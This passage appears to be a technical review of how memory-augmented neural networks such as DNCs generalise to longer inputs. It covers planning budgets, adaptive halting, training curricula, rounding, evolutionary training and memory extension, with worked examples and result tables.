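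A DNC's full state also includes the memory matrix, the usage figures, the links and the head positions. Passing on all of this would start the network with a memory full of old data, which it would have to learn to ignore or overwrite. If it received only the cell state, the controller would start halfway through a list with an empty memory, which might never happen in real use. The results with random noise suggest that such unrealistic starts help less, so the choice of what to pass on could matter a good deal.

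A controller can receive unfamiliar inputs even if its cell state is familiar. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu could focus on the state because the words at position 10,000 of a text are much like those at position 1,000. But a DNC's controller also receives the vectors that its heads read. On a longer list, more slots compete in each lookup and the links have had more time to blur, so these vectors can be less accurate than any in training, whether the controller is an LSTM or a feedforward network.

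## Allowing enough steps to compute the answer

A DNC makes one write and a few reads at each step, so the number of steps limits how much of a procedure it can carry out. The planning budget is the number of steps it may take between the end of the input and the start of the answer. During these steps the network receives only zeros as input, but it can still read, write and update its state. Earlier DNC experiments allowed no planning steps or, on harder tasks, ten. In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) argue that a small fixed budget can stop a DNC from generalising to larger inputs.

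### Steps in the standard tasks

Ofner and Kern gave their networks 2N + 2 steps to sort N symbols, only two more than it takes to read the list and write it out. This is enough because the networks can pick the next smallest item at each output step instead of working out the whole order first.

A single lookup can find that item. Suppose the network stores the numerals 0 to 4 as vectors at angles of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees from a fixed key. Their cosine similarities to the key are 1, 0.94, 0.77, 0.50 and 0.17, so a sharp enough lookup selects the smallest numeral in memory. The network outputs that numeral, erases it and repeats the lookup. Equal numerals tie, so the network also needs some way to take them one at a time. A DNC searches all the remaining items in one step, whereas an ordinary computer sorting by this method would have to search through them for every output.

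Search takes N + 4 steps plus one for each match, or 21 steps for 15 elements with two matches. Formula evaluation takes only N + 2 steps, and the answer is due one step after the end-of-input flag, so the network has to evaluate the formula while reading it. The hand-worked evaluation in the table of truth values does this by performing one operation at each closing bracket. But a DNC that has to pass discarded markers on its way back to a stored operation needs extra steps, and the next symbol arrives even if it hasn't finished.

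With a planning phase, the network could store the whole formula and then evaluate it, starting from the innermost brackets. At two steps per operation, the evaluation would take 6 planning steps for a formula of 13 symbols and 48 for one of 97.

In the circular shift task, a fixed number of planning steps could be too few for long lists. Finding the midpoint by moving two heads towards each other takes about N/2 extra steps for a list of N elements, so ten planning steps would be enough up to about length 20. A network trained on lists of up to 15 elements could therefore learn the method perfectly but run out of steps on lists longer than about 20.

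### The argument against a fixed budget

Shamshoum and colleagues make a general argument from complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. They compare the DNC with a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and changes one cell of a tape at a time.

1. For many problems, the time a Turing machine needs on an input of size $n$ has a lower bound $B(n)$ that grows with $n$.
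2. A DNC is equivalent to a Turing machine, but it may learn to store data more efficiently. One slot could hold a node of a graph together with its neighbours, for example, so that one read does the work of several.
3. This makes the DNC faster by a factor of at most $k$, which is a constant because a slot's vector can represent only a limited amount of information.
4. The DNC therefore needs at least $B(n)/k$ steps, and for large enough inputs this exceeds any fixed budget.

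For example, if $B(n) = n$ and $k = 5$, ten steps could be enough for inputs up to size 50 but can't be enough for inputs of size 100, no matter how well the network is trained.

The third premise is the weak one because it limits how much a slot can hold, but not how many slots the network can use at once. A Turing machine may have to pass over every cell on a tape to find an item, while a DNC compares its key with all $N$ slots in one step. The saving is roughly proportional to $N$, which must grow with the input for the network to store it. The factor $k$ can then grow as fast as $B(n)$, so $B(n)/k$ need not grow at all.

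Total running time also differs from planning time, because a DNC has already taken $n$ steps by the time it finishes reading $n$ elements. A lower bound on total running time proportional to $n$ therefore doesn't imply that the DNC needs any planning steps.

The published bound for shortest paths doesn't close these gaps. Shamshoum and colleagues cite a lower bound of $\log^3 n$ on the time, but in *A lower bound for the shortest path problem* (Mulmuley and Shah, 2001), that figure is the bit length of the edge weights. The paper's time bound is of the order of $\log n$, on an idealised parallel computer with many processors. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* gives a bound of the same form for graphs that can be drawn without edges crossing.

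It is fairer to compare a DNC with a parallel computer than with a Turing machine, but $\log n$ grows very slowly. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so a bound of this kind would not clearly rule out a ten-step solution even for a graph with 1,000 nodes. The bound also applies to graphs with weighted edges, whereas the DNC has to find the path with the fewest edges.

Counting lookups that depend on one another would make the argument stronger. To follow a path, the network finds an edge leaving the start node, reads which node it leads to, and uses that node as the next key, so each lookup can't begin until the previous one has finished. If each lookup follows one edge, and the network hasn't worked out any of the path while reading the input, a path of 20 edges takes about 20 lookups in a row.

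By this count, the time depends on path length, not graph size. A lookup can also follow several branches at once. If node 3 has edges to nodes 7 and 9, and each node has its own place in the stored vector, a blended read can return a vector with 0.5 in the places for 7 and 9. Paths in the training graphs had only 2 to 5 edges, so ten steps might be enough for a very efficient procedure. Only experiments can show whether gradient descent finds such a procedure.

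### Ten steps against a budget that grows

In the shortest-path experiments, a DNC received a graph as a list of edges, one per step, followed by the start and target nodes. After a planning phase, it had to output the edges of a shortest path in order. The training curriculum moved from easy graphs to harder ones, the largest with 75 edges. Shamshoum and colleagues compared planning budgets of ten steps, several larger constants and an adaptive budget of one step per edge. To test on larger graphs, they added memory slots and corrected the lookups for the larger memory, so that a shortage of slots wouldn't determine the result.

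The network with ten planning steps generalised poorly to larger graphs, and the one with the adaptive budget did much better. The largest constant budget came closest to the adaptive one, but training with it took four times as much computation. The researchers estimated computation from the total number of steps in training, because every step takes the same amount.

Training with the adaptive budget took about as much computation as training with the ten-step budget. This is surprising, because a graph with 45 edges takes about 95 steps in total with the adaptive budget and 60 with the ten-step budget. The network with the adaptive budget presumably needed fewer examples to get through the curriculum.

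The results on the other three tasks were more mixed.

| Task | Largest training input | Memory slots in training | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 75 edges | 200 | large improvement |
| Convex hull | 35 points | 50 | clear improvement |
| Minimum cut | 25 nodes | 200 | small improvement, still poor on larger inputs |
| Associative recall | 25 items | 100 | none, sometimes worse |

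The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. For this task, the adaptive budget was 1.5 steps per point, although other multiples worked about as well. A constant budget of 50 steps worked nearly as well on larger inputs, but training took more than twice as much computation.

The complexity argument does not easily explain that near tie. At the training maximum of 35 points, the adaptive budget is about 52 steps, close to the constant budget of 50. At 70 points, the adaptive budget rises to 105. If the number of steps had to grow with the input, the constant budget should have performed much worse. Having enough steps during training seems to have mattered more than adding steps for longer inputs.

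Associative recall is the task that needs the least planning, because a DNC can find the queried item with one lookup and follow one link to the next item. The ten-step network generalised well, and the network with the adaptive budget learned an equally quick but less effective procedure. Larger budgets can make training less stable because gradient descent has to trace errors back through every planning step.

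Minimum cut was too hard with any budget tested. This task requires finding the smallest set of edges whose removal splits the graph in two, and the best known algorithm takes time roughly proportional to the square of the input size. Shamshoum and colleagues tried a larger budget equal to the number of nodes times the number of edges, or 1,500 steps for a graph with 25 nodes and 60 edges. Training was long and unstable, and the extra steps didn't help.

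They also tried a quadratic budget on shortest path, which gives 5,625 steps for a graph with 75 edges. Training was so slow that they stopped after 3,000 iterations of the final lesson, compared with 100,000 for the other budgets. Even so, this network was more accurate on large graphs than the networks with smaller budgets. It also needed a nearly constant number of planning steps to reach its answer.

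If a nearly constant number of steps is enough, the task doesn't require a budget that grows with the graph. The extra time seems to have helped the network learn a better procedure, which then ran quickly. Shamshoum and colleagues suggest that long planning phases forced the network to get good at holding a finished answer, so training could then improve how it stored the graph. This is only a preliminary result from an unfinished run, but it fits the convex hull result better than the complexity argument does.

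This study did not include sorting, search or formula evaluation, so it provides no direct evidence about them. Sorting would probably benefit least from a planning phase, since the network already has a step for every item it outputs. Formula evaluation looks more promising, because a planning phase would make a different procedure possible. Training Ofner and Kern's DNCs with one planning step per symbol would test this, though it would nearly double the training computation for that task, since a formula of 15 symbols would take 32 steps instead of 17.

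### Accuracy at different numbers of steps

A network that fails on large graphs with ten planning steps might have learned a good procedure and simply run out of time. To check this, Shamshoum and colleagues took trained networks and varied the number of planning steps from 0 to 300 without retraining. Let $A_n(p)$ be the accuracy on inputs of size $n$ with $p$ planning steps. They then looked for the smallest number of steps that gives more than 90% of the best accuracy:

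$$p^*(n) = \min\{\,p : A_n(p) > 0.9\,\max_q A_n(q)\,\}$$

For example, if accuracy on graphs of a certain size peaks at 80%, $p^*$ is the smallest number of steps at which accuracy exceeds 72%.

The shortest-path network trained with 10 planning steps worked only when given about 5 to 15, and extra steps didn't help it on larger graphs. It had learned a procedure tied to the length of its planning phase, so its behaviour depended on the number of steps since the end of the input, which is a coordinate in He and Wu's terms.

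By contrast, the network trained with one step per edge had low accuracy with too few steps, but its accuracy then rose sharply and stayed high even with many more steps than it needed. The network had apparently finished computing and was holding its answer until the signal to output it. The rise came at about $p^*(n) = n$, including on graphs much larger than those in training. So the procedure took about as long as the training budget allowed, and its running time grew in the same way on new inputs.

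The network has to learn to hold an answer. Without new input, the controller must stop changing the relevant slots and stay in a state that leads back to itself. A fixed budget never requires this, because the answer only has to be ready at one fixed step. With one step per edge, the length of the planning phase varies from graph to graph, so a network that relies on a fixed delay will often be wrong. Some of the adaptive budget's advantage may therefore come from this variation rather than the extra time. Training with budgets drawn at random from the same range, regardless of graph size, would separate the two explanations.

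A plateau is evidence of a stable procedure, but it doesn't guarantee generalisation. On associative recall, the network with a large constant budget held its answer well but failed on larger inputs. The convex hull networks had no plateau, yet those with larger budgets did better on larger inputs than the ten-step network.

### Adding a random number of steps

Even with one planning step per edge, some runs failed on larger graphs, although the runs differed only in their random initialisation. The failed networks were sensitive to the exact number of steps, like the networks trained with ten steps, and only the successful ones reached a plateau. Shamshoum and colleagues concluded that the failed networks had overfitted to the planning budget.

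As a remedy, they continued training these networks with a random number of extra planning steps. This number follows a geometric distribution, in which planning has the same chance of ending at each extra step. They set this chance so that the number of extra steps would be no larger than the original budget at least 95% of the time. For a budget of 25 steps, that means a chance of about 11% per step and about 8 extra steps on average. Because the end of planning is unpredictable, the network does best by finishing the computation early and keeping the answer ready.

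On associative recall, this further training with a random number of extra steps greatly improved a failed network's accuracy on larger inputs and gave it a plateau. A control network always received the average number of extra steps, and its accuracy barely changed. The improvement therefore came from the randomness, not from the extra steps themselves. The method also repaired a failed shortest-path network.

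The control makes this the most convincing part of the study, although the evidence comes from only a few repaired networks and doesn't show how often the method works. The method needs no new component and only brief further training. Using random extra steps from the start of training might prevent the failures altogether, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Letting the network decide when to stop

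An adaptive budget still requires someone to choose the formula for the number of steps. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Graves proposed letting a recurrent network learn how many steps to take. The network can update its state several times before moving to the next input element. After each update, a halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the updates stop once these numbers add up to almost 1.

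Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The total passes 1 at the third update, so the network stops there. It averages the three results with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, where 0.3 is the remainder needed to bring the total to exactly 1. To discourage needless computation, training penalises the network in proportion to the number of updates plus the remainder, which is 3.3 here. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies the same rule to the layers of a non-recurrent network.

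Because the number of updates changes only in whole steps, gradient descent lowers the cost through the remainder, which varies continuously. If the second halting value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the number of updates is still three, but the remainder falls to 0.2 and the cost to 3.2. The network can therefore learn gradually to stop after two updates.

This kind of halting lets a network take extra steps anywhere in the input, whereas a planning phase adds them only at the end. For example, a DNC evaluating a formula could spend several updates at a closing bracket to get past discarded markers.

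The results depend heavily on the penalty for each update. If it is too high, the network stops too early, and if it is too low, the network may compute for longer than necessary. PonderNet, a successor from 2021, treats the stopping time as random. At each update, the network has some chance of stopping if it hasn't already stopped. If these chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for the first three updates, the overall probabilities of stopping at each are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Training minimises the average error over the possible stopping times and mildly favours stopping early.

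*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) applied PonderNet's method to looped Transformers, which use the same layer repeatedly and so can compute for longer without new weights. The models added two decimal numbers written with the last digit first, so that 23 + 18 = 41 became 32 + 81 = 14. They received no information about the digits' positions. The table shows how long the numbers could be while the models still got more than 99% of answers entirely right.

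| Digits per number in training | Longest numbers above 99% | Multiple of the training maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1–20 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 1–40 | 72 | 1.8 |

The models used more loops for longer answers, even beyond the training range. Ibrahimli and colleagues examined the state after each loop and found that the correct digits became readable one after another, starting with the last digit of the sum. The models became more likely to stop only after the relevant digit was available. This pattern is consistent with column-by-column addition, but the researchers note that they only observed it and didn't test whether the models depend on it.

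A comparison model that always ran 40 loops learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits but was much less reliable at 21 to 30. This resembles the failure of the DNC with ten planning steps, but the comparison rests on a single run. Removing learned halting also removed the training on answers from many different loops, and that training could itself encourage a more general procedure. Training a model without a halting unit to answer after a random number of loops would show how much the decision to stop contributes.

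Learned halting is also not the strongest known method for addition. In Ibrahimli and colleagues' comparison, Transformers given labels for the digits' positions generalised from 20 digits in training to 100 with 99% accuracy. The researchers' own models had to discover how to line up the digits, which is harder but probably more relevant to problems where no one knows the right labels in advance.

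A halting rule for a DNC could use its memory. Shamshoum and colleagues mention a memory-augmented network from 2020 in which the choice to continue depended partly on how far attention to the memory had moved between steps. A DNC that keeps its answer unchanged might provide a similar signal, since its read weightings should stop changing once it has finished. The rule would still have to work on longer inputs, where blurred lookups could keep the weightings changing or make them settle too soon.

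## Training on short sequences: order, supervision and random starts

Two DNCs with the same memory, controller and planning budget can learn procedures that behave very differently on longer inputs, because the result also depends on the order of the training examples, the random seed, and how much of the solution the researchers reveal. The most effective training methods usually supply part of the procedure, so any comparison has to account for that help.

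### From easy lessons to hard ones

A curriculum starts with short or easy examples and moves on to harder ones. Shamshoum and colleagues tested their DNCs on the current lesson every 1,000 training steps and moved on once accuracy passed 80%. The convex hull curriculum had four lessons, with 5–20, 10–20, 15–25 and 20–35 points. The shortest-path curriculum had 14 lessons, with gradually larger graphs, more edges and longer paths.

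The lessons gradually drop the smallest examples, and the last convex hull lesson contains no sets of fewer than 20 points. The trained networks lost accuracy on very small inputs, which Shamshoum and colleagues attribute to forgetting, since the end of training concentrates on large examples. The loss also weakly suggests that the networks had learned something specific to size, because a rule that works the same way at every size should be harder to forget only for small inputs.

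Mixing in old lessons is a simple remedy. Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2019), in *Learning Algorithmic Solutions to Symbolic Planning Tasks with a Neural Computer Architecture*, trained a memory-augmented network to search for solutions to puzzles. They drew 20% of each batch from earlier lessons and another 25% from examples the network had got wrong. The network also had to solve 5,000 examples in a row before moving to the next lesson. This is much stricter than an 80% threshold, which lets a network move on while still getting up to one answer in five wrong. But a network that never becomes perfect on the first lesson would not reach the second.

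Training time depends on how much the sequence length grows between lessons. A pass through a sequence of length $T$ takes time proportional to $T$, so if every lesson needs the same number of examples, a curriculum that reaches length $T$ by adding one element at a time takes time proportional to $T^2$. Rae and colleagues therefore increased the maximum length exponentially. With doubling, the lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 add up to 8,191, whereas all the lengths from 1 to 4,096 add up to about 8.4 million.

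None of these studies compared the same network with and without a curriculum on longer inputs. Ofner and Kern used no curriculum, drawing a length from 5 to 15 at random for each batch, and many of their networks still worked well beyond length 15.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, which measures how many training examples a network needs to add numbers modulo $m$. With $m = 2$, an LSTM trained only on final answers needed 54 examples to handle lengths 2 to 30 when the lengths were mixed, but only 16 when the researchers used up all the sequences of one length before moving to the next. There are 12 binary sequences of length 2 or 3, so those 16 examples probably included nothing longer than four symbols.

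The advantage doesn't hold for every task. With $m = 5$ and lengths up to 10, the LSTM needed 707 examples when lengths were mixed, but about 22,700 when the shortest came first. These results show that a recurrent network can learn a rule from very short sequences when the rule needs only two states. However, they come from the best of 15 runs on networks without external memory, so they don't show how training order would affect a typical DNC.

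A curriculum requires ranking examples by difficulty, but it doesn't require knowing the procedure that solves the task. Lists are easy to rank by length, while formulas are harder to rank because their difficulty also depends on how deeply they are nested.

### Differences between trials

Trials with the same examples and settings can produce very different results. The table shows Ofner and Kern's accuracies, averaged over lengths 2 to 45, for ten trials of each DNC.

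| Task | Controller | Median | Best | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | LSTM | 74% | 95% | 74% | 17 |
| Copy | Feedforward | 97% | 100% | 88% | 21 |
| Copy | LSTM with both constraints | 95% | 100% | 94% | 6 |
| Sort | LSTM | 81% | 86% | 80% | 4 |
| Sort | Feedforward | 98% | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| Sort | LSTM with both constraints | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0 |

On copying, the best trial with an ordinary LSTM controller matches the median trial with both constraints, so an LSTM controller can learn to copy longer lists but rarely does. On sorting, even the best LSTM trial is well below the other controllers' medians. A single average can mislead, because the feedforward controller's median on copying is 97% but a few very bad trials lower its mean to 88%.

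The number of trials needed depends on the size of the difference. If two networks both have a standard deviation of 17 points, the difference between their means over ten trials each has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so a gap of 15 could be chance. A standard calculation at the 5% significance level gives about 12 trials per network to detect a true difference of 20 points four times out of five, and about 45 to detect a difference of 10 points. Distinguishing a network that succeeds in 35% of runs from one that succeeds in 70% takes about 28 runs of each.

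These figures are rough because the scores bunch up near 100%, but they suggest that ten trials are enough to detect only large effects. Ofner and Kern's own tests are consistent with this. On copying, they found a significant difference between the ordinary LSTM and the one with both constraints, but none between the constrained LSTM and the feedforward controller.

Researchers can also restart runs that go badly. Tanneberg and colleagues automatically restarted any run that hadn't mastered a lesson within 2,500 iterations. This removes runs that fail on the training task, but not those that learn it perfectly and then fail on longer inputs. Shamshoum and colleagues' shortest-path network failed in this second way on larger graphs, before they repaired it with random extra planning steps. Finding such runs requires longer examples, as does choosing checkpoints.

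### What the memory contains at the start

Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, compared three kinds of starting values for a network's memory, with ten runs each: a tiny constant (0.000001), random numbers, and values learned during training.

Initialising the memory to a constant worked best on all three tasks. On copying, the NTM reached near-zero error about 3.5 times as fast with a constant as with learned values, and it didn't solve the task in the time allowed with random values. On associative recall, the constant was 1.15 times as fast as learned values and 5.3 times as fast as random ones. On repeat copy, it was 1.43 times as fast as learned values and 1.35 times as fast as random ones. Five of the seven public NTM implementations that Collier and Beel examined used random values, which may explain some of the NTM's reputation for being hard to train.

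One likely reason is that lookup by content compares a key with every slot, including the unused ones. Unused slots with identical contents all resemble the key equally, but one with random contents can match it by chance, and reading that slot adds noise.

Collier and Beel tested only on the training lengths, so they measured how fast the networks learned, not how well they transferred to longer inputs. In principle, random initial contents could help with transfer by training the network from more starting states, as state passing does for language models. But state passing worked best with realistic states, and a memory full of random numbers isn't realistic. A constant initial value adds no parameters and requires no assumptions about the task. Learned initial values add one parameter for every number in the memory (2,560 for the 128 slots of 20 numbers in this study) and don't cover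 slots added later.

### Answers, execution steps and partial programs

Ofner and Kern trained their DNCs on answers alone, which requires the least knowledge of the solution. Shamshoum and colleagues gave slightly more help by sometimes replacing the network's previous predicted edge with the correct one as it wrote out a path, so that one early mistake didn't disrupt the rest of the answer. This still didn't show the network how to find the path.

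Training on execution steps shows a network the whole procedure. The neural programmer-interpreter, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015, is trained on traces that list, in order, the subprograms to run for each example, so it only has to learn which operation comes next. For column addition, the steps might be to add the two digits, write the result, record the carry and move left.

A controller can still go wrong on a long trace if its state changes with the number of steps. Cai, Shin and Song (2017) dealt with this by adding recursion, in which a program does part of the work and then calls itself on the rest. To add two 50-digit numbers, it adds the last column and calls itself on the remaining 49. If every call starts with a fresh controller state, the network does the same thing in the 50th column as in the first. Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning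 to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, credits this combination with extrapolating to sequences of any length.

A programmer can also write part of the procedure and train a neural network to do the rest. Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues did this with Forth, a language built around stacks, in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (2017). Their sorting programs contain the loops of bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. In the "compare" version, a small network learns only when to swap two numbers, while in the "permute" version it also learns how to rearrange them. The networks learned from a few hundred pairs of unsorted and sorted lists, without traces.

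The table gives the percentage of correct symbols. The comparison model is an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network, which reads the whole list and then writes the answer.

| Model | Test length | Trained on length 2 | Trained on length 3 | Trained on length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | 8 | 100 | 100 | 49.2 |
| Compare | 64 | 100 | 100 | 20.7 |
| Permute | 8 | 100 | 100 | 19.8 |
| Permute | 64 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 |
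| Sequence-to-sequence | 8 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 39.1 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 64 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |

After training on lists of two numbers, both programs sort 64 numbers perfectly. The programmer has supplied everything that depends on length, so a network that correctly handles all 100 ordered pairs of digits will sort a list of any length. Bošnjak and colleagues also rounded the values in memory during testing, so small errors couldn't build up.

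The failure at length 4 comes from unstable training. Sorting four numbers takes 120 machine states, and gradient descent has to trace errors back through all of them. On column addition, which takes fewer steps, the researchers trained successfully on inputs of up to 24 digits and tested on 128. Longer examples can therefore make training harder when the number of steps grows quickly, but the Stack-RNNs that reversed strings needed them to avoid memorising.

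The form of the intermediate steps also matters for Transformers. Several earlier studies had found that training Transformers to write out such steps barely improved length generalisation. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, made each step a copy of the previous one with a few small changes, like the tape of a Turing machine. They combined this with a position encoding already known to help Transformers copy long texts. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model got 98% of 100-digit additions entirely right, and 97% of multiplications of a 100-digit number by a one- or three-digit number. Results on longer inputs still varied considerably between random starts.

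The timing of intermediate steps also matters for recurrent networks. In one task, the network adds numbers modulo 5, so the inputs 2, 1, 0, 3 and 4 give running totals of 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. For lengths up to 10, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 707 examples when trained on only the final answer, 107 when it had to output each running total as the number arrived, and about 28,400 when it had to list all the totals after the input had ended. In the last case, the LSTM has to store the whole input in a state of fixed size, and it also failed on longer sequences. For lengths up to 20, transformers instead needed far fewer examples with the totals at the end (1,700) than with the totals alongside the input (two million).

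An external memory should make the late format easier for a recurrent network, because the network can store the input and reread it. This is consistent with the results of Faria and Candido Junior, whose NTMs learned from written-out steps and sometimes transferred perfectly.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether learning one length helps with others. They divided the total number of examples that separate networks needed, one network per length, by the number that a single network needed for all the lengths together. If the separate networks need 900 examples in total and the joint one needs 300, this sharing factor is 3. Recurrent networks scored well above 1 when trained with final answers or with running totals alongside the input, and in both cases they also worked on longer sequences. Transformers scored only 0.28 with the running totals at the end, so learning the lengths together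 took more examples than learning them separately.

Written-out steps are easy to generate for sorting or addition only because the algorithm is already known. A partial program requires less knowledge of the algorithm, but its author still has to know how the amount of work grows with the size of the input. Neither method shows that a network can discover an unknown procedure.

### Rounding internal values

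Small errors build up when a DNC follows imperfect links. Rounding can stop this kind of build-up. If a value that should stay at 1 slips to 0.99, rounding it to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1 after every step restores it to 1 before the next. This works for any number of steps, as long as the error in each step is less than 0.25, half the gap between levels.

Robinson applied this kind of rounding after training. The method starts with two levels and adds more until the rounded network is as accurate as the original on validation sequences of length 30. Some networks need so many levels that rounding has little effect. For these, Robinson added a loss term during training that measures how far the $c$ rounded values $a_i$ are from their nearest levels $b$:

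$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{digital}} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \min_b |a_i - b|$$

With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, the values 0.9 and 0.45 are 0.1 and 0.05 from the nearest level, so the loss is 0.075.

Robinson tested the Neural GPU, which repeatedly applies the same small operation across the whole sequence at once, and a network with a localised memory. The second network's heads read and write at only one position and move at most one place per step. Positions can fall between slots, so a head at position 3.2 reads a mixture of 80% of slot 3 and 20% of slot 4. Robinson trained the networks on sequences of 8 to 20 elements, and the table gives their accuracy at length 900.

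| Network | Copy | Add | Add with long carries | Check brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | 100% | 97% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Neural GPU, rounded | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Localised memory | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Localised memory, rounded | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Localised memory, rounded, with digital loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rounding removed the Neural GPU's errors in addition, which is good evidence that accumulated inaccuracy caused them. It helped less with brackets. On that task, Robinson found that the number of distinct internal states grew exponentially with length in the Neural GPU, while the localised memory network used 76 states at every length tested. This growth may explain the Neural GPU's remaining errors, though Robinson didn't establish that it caused them.

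The localised memory network's accuracy on copying was close to chance until the digital loss made five levels sufficient. The Neural GPU's perfect copying is less impressive because the model receives the whole sequence at once and only has to leave it unchanged.

The results extend to sequences 45 times the maximum training length, without traces or a partly written program. But Robinson didn't report how much results varied between runs, and didn't test an NTM or a DNC. The localised memory network was also harder to train and often needed a curriculum of gradually longer sequences.

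Rounding assumes that the solution needs only a few distinct values at each point. This suits copying and bracket matching, but not a growing count in a single cell or the fractional positions in Ofner and Kern's search task. Ofner and Kern rounded their sorting networks' outputs to the nearest numeral when scoring them, but that can't stop errors from accumulating in the memory or the controller.

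### Evolution instead of gradients

A memory that reads exactly one slot avoids blurred reads, but ordinary gradient descent can't train such an all-or-nothing choice directly. Evolutionary training can, because it needs only a score for each network.

Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2021), in *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers*, used natural evolution strategies. At each iteration, the method makes $P$ randomly altered copies of the network, scores them, and moves the weights $\theta$ towards the changes that did well:

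$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{P\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{P} f(\theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the random change to copy $i$, $\sigma$ sets its size, $f$ is the score and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If raising a weight gives a score of 80 and lowering it by the same amount gives 60, the update raises the weight.

The network, called the Neural Harvard Computer, also separates data from control. The controller receives signals about the numbers in a list, but never the numbers themselves, and selects which slots to use and which operation to apply. Separate modules, which the researchers write by hand or train in advance, carry out the operations. A rule learned on binary numbers therefore also worked on decimal ones once the researchers had replaced these modules.

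The network was trained on 11 tasks at difficulty levels up to 10, with 15 runs per task. At level 1,000, all 15 runs were perfect on search and arithmetic expressions, 14 on copying, 12 on addition and 11 on sorting. A single sorting problem at that level takes over a million correct steps. On arithmetic expressions, the network learned to reuse its memory slots as a stack. The researchers suggest that the failed runs slightly changed slots they had already read, which did no harm on short inputs but added up on long ones.

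These results are far better than any DNC has achieved on sorting, but they are not due to evolution alone. The researchers also put a DNC's memory system into the same modular design and trained it by evolution. All its runs copied correctly up to level 10, but none did at level 100, and it didn't complete the first level of sorting. Removing one of the new memory mechanisms, a record of which slot the network had read before each write, also stopped the Neural Harvard Computer from learning to sort.

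The training also requires someone to know the procedure already, because the score counts how often the network applied the right operation to the right data at the right step. Tanneberg and colleagues point out that a single score gives much less guidance than gradients, which specify how to change every weight. But the score still provides more information about the solution than training on answers alone. They leave learning with less feedback to future work.

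Each update also requires running many altered copies of the network, and random changes become a less efficient way to find improvements as the number of weights grows. In their 2019 study, Tanneberg and colleagues evolved only about 1,600 parameters, using 20 altered copies per iteration. An LSTM with 128 units has over 65,000 recurrent weights alone, so training a controller of that size in the same way would probably take far more computation.

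## Enlarging the memory after training

Ofner and Kern's constrained networks handled 39 elements on copying and 48 on sorting. These lengths were fairly close to the limit set by their 50 memory slots, so better training could have added only a few more elements. Memory extension raises the limit by giving a trained network more slots without retraining it. This is possible because the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of slots.

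The limit applies only to what the network has to store at once. In 2016, Graves and colleagues trained a DNC with ten slots to copy ten short sequences in turn, totalling 50 vectors. The network freed each slot after reading it and reused it for a later sequence. Reusing slots can't help with a single list of 60 random vectors, because the network has to store all of them before it outputs the first. But a network that sorts with five counters needs hardly any slots, and one that evaluates formulas while reading them needs only enough slots for the unfinished operations.

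Training with 500 slots from the start would increase the exact link matrix from 2,500 entries to 250,000. The network would have to update these entries at every training step, even though a list of 15 elements would leave about 485 slots empty. Adding the slots after training limits this extra computation to the long inputs that need them.

### The first memory extension

Graves and colleagues argued that the DNC's allocation mechanism works the same way for any memory size, so a trained network should be able to move to a larger memory. They tested this on graph traversal. The network reads a graph as a list of connections, each with a start node, an end node and a label, such as two neighbouring Underground stations and the line between them. It then receives a starting node and a series of labels, and must output every connection along the route they define.

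The researchers trained one DNC with 256 slots, then varied the number of slots and the size of the graph. For each combination, they counted how many of 100 routes, each 1 to 10 steps long, the network got completely right. The number of slots it needed closely matched the number of connections in the graph, and it used whatever memory was available. They also proposed a memory that would add slots whenever every slot's usage passed a set threshold.

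The argument is correct for allocation. If one slot is completely empty and is first in the usage order, it gets all the allocation weight, whether the memory has 50 slots or 500. Extra slots don't affect the links either, because a new slot has no links until the network writes to it. But they do affect content lookup, because its softmax divides the weight among all the slots, including the empty ones.

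### How extra slots blur a lookup

Suppose one slot matches the key exactly, with similarity 1, and the other $N-1$ slots have similarity 0. The matching slot then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N - 1}$$

With a strength of $\beta = 5$, $e^{\beta}$ is about 148. Among 50 slots, the right slot gets 148 / (148 + 49) = 0.75 of the weight. Among 500 slots, it gets only 148 / (148 + 499) = 0.23, although the key and the stored data are the same.

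To restore the original weight after going from $N$ to $N'$ slots, $e^{\beta}$ has to grow by the same factor as the number of competing slots. The new strength is therefore

$$\beta' = \beta + \ln\frac{N'-1}{N-1}$$

When the memory grows from 50 to 500 slots, the added strength is $\ln(499/49)$, or about 2.3. The table shows the weight of the correct slot at several strengths.

| Strength | 50 slots | 500 slots |
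|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
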